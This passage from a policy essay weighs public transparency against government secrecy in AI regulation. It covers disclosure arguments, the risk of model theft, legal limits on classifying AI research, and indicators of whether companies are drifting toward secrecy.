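Advocates of public transparency don't all have the same reason for it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that information helps consumers, the public and future policymakers make better decisions. Ziosi and colleagues emphasise the benefit to policymakers. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, and that disclosure produces evidence that makes the choice easier. Both research teams and Americans for Responsible Innovation also want independent verification.

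Some people accept government control over dangerous models but object to secret decisions. Brad Carson, who heads the political group Public First, told CNN that it was appropriate for the government to recall dangerous AI models, but he called its treatment of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a stake in the matter because its product had just been blocked, but published criteria would also make it harder to protect a favoured company.

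The case for much tighter security rests on the risk that models will be stolen. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo at OpenAI titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he later argued publicly for locking down the companies. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants the government to treat them as strategic national assets. He points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy and says he values transparency deeply, but he thinks it can't stop Chinese intelligence services from stealing a model or prevent China from building an equivalent first.

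He is surely right that publishing a framework doesn't stop a thief, but that is a reason to add security measures alongside disclosure. The two conflict mainly where a description would help an attacker. The Reuters investigation supports his belief that the companies' security was weak, but that doesn't by itself mean officials should decide which test results the public may read.

A government that tried to classify private AI research would face legal obstacles. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such classification a classic *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts very rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a classification system and argue that Congress would have to authorize one. The Act itself covers only nuclear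 information, but Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* suggests that it might make a model's weights secret from the start if the public could extract nuclear secrets from them.

A middle position is to tell the government nearly everything and the public less. The EU's code already works this way for the companies that signed it. Semafor's columnist defends a version of this approach for the United States. He concedes that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars. But he argues that the federal evaluations give the government an early look at what models can do, including for its own offensive hacking, and aren't really certificates of safety. He says the government would want to keep what it learns private anyway.

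This position depends heavily on how capable and independent the officials are. The federal testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Outsiders who had never seen the findings couldn't tell if it did. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that both technology companies and policy groups are worried about the government's lack of openness, so the objection doesn't come only from people who want stricter regulation.

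### Evidence for and against convergence

An increase in redactions would be one sign that AI companies were moving toward classification, but the count alone could mislead. A company that starts describing its security failures in detail may need to black out more lines than one that never mentions them. Recording each redaction's subject and reason would be more useful. If companies increasingly cited national security to withhold information they used to publish, that would suggest a change in who decides what to publish, especially if an official had asked them to remove it. More redactions for trade secrets would only show that companies were withholding more.

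The length of system cards is an even poorer measure, since a company can add fifty pages of harmless benchmarks. Researchers could instead track results on the same test from one model to the next. If a developer had published its models' scores on a virology test for five releases, then stopped publishing them without explanation when the score rose sharply, that would be worrying however long the new system card was.

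Government orders would be the clearest evidence of who decides. The directive to Anthropic temporarily restricted access. A permanent rule requiring staff to get federal approval to work on certain models would go much further, as would an order forbidding a company to publish its own test results. So would prosecuting an employee for warning the public about a danger, rather than for selling secrets to a competitor or a foreign state. Such orders may themselves be secret, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that none exist.

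Several things would be evidence against convergence. The White House could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, or the federal testing centre could resume releasing its reports. After fixing a security weakness, developers could restore the passages they had redacted because of it. They could also let outside evaluators examine architectures and publish a judgement on whether the models can still be monitored.

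It will be harder to show that the laws made a difference, because they cover so few companies and the threat of espionage has grown at the same time. Researchers could compare subjects that the laws require developers to discuss, such as the security of unreleased weights, with subjects they leave out, such as architecture. If companies became more secretive about architecture but kept publishing useful detail about security, the duty to publish would be a plausible explanation. If the descriptions of security became just as uninformative, the laws would have kept companies publishing documents that contain little useful information.
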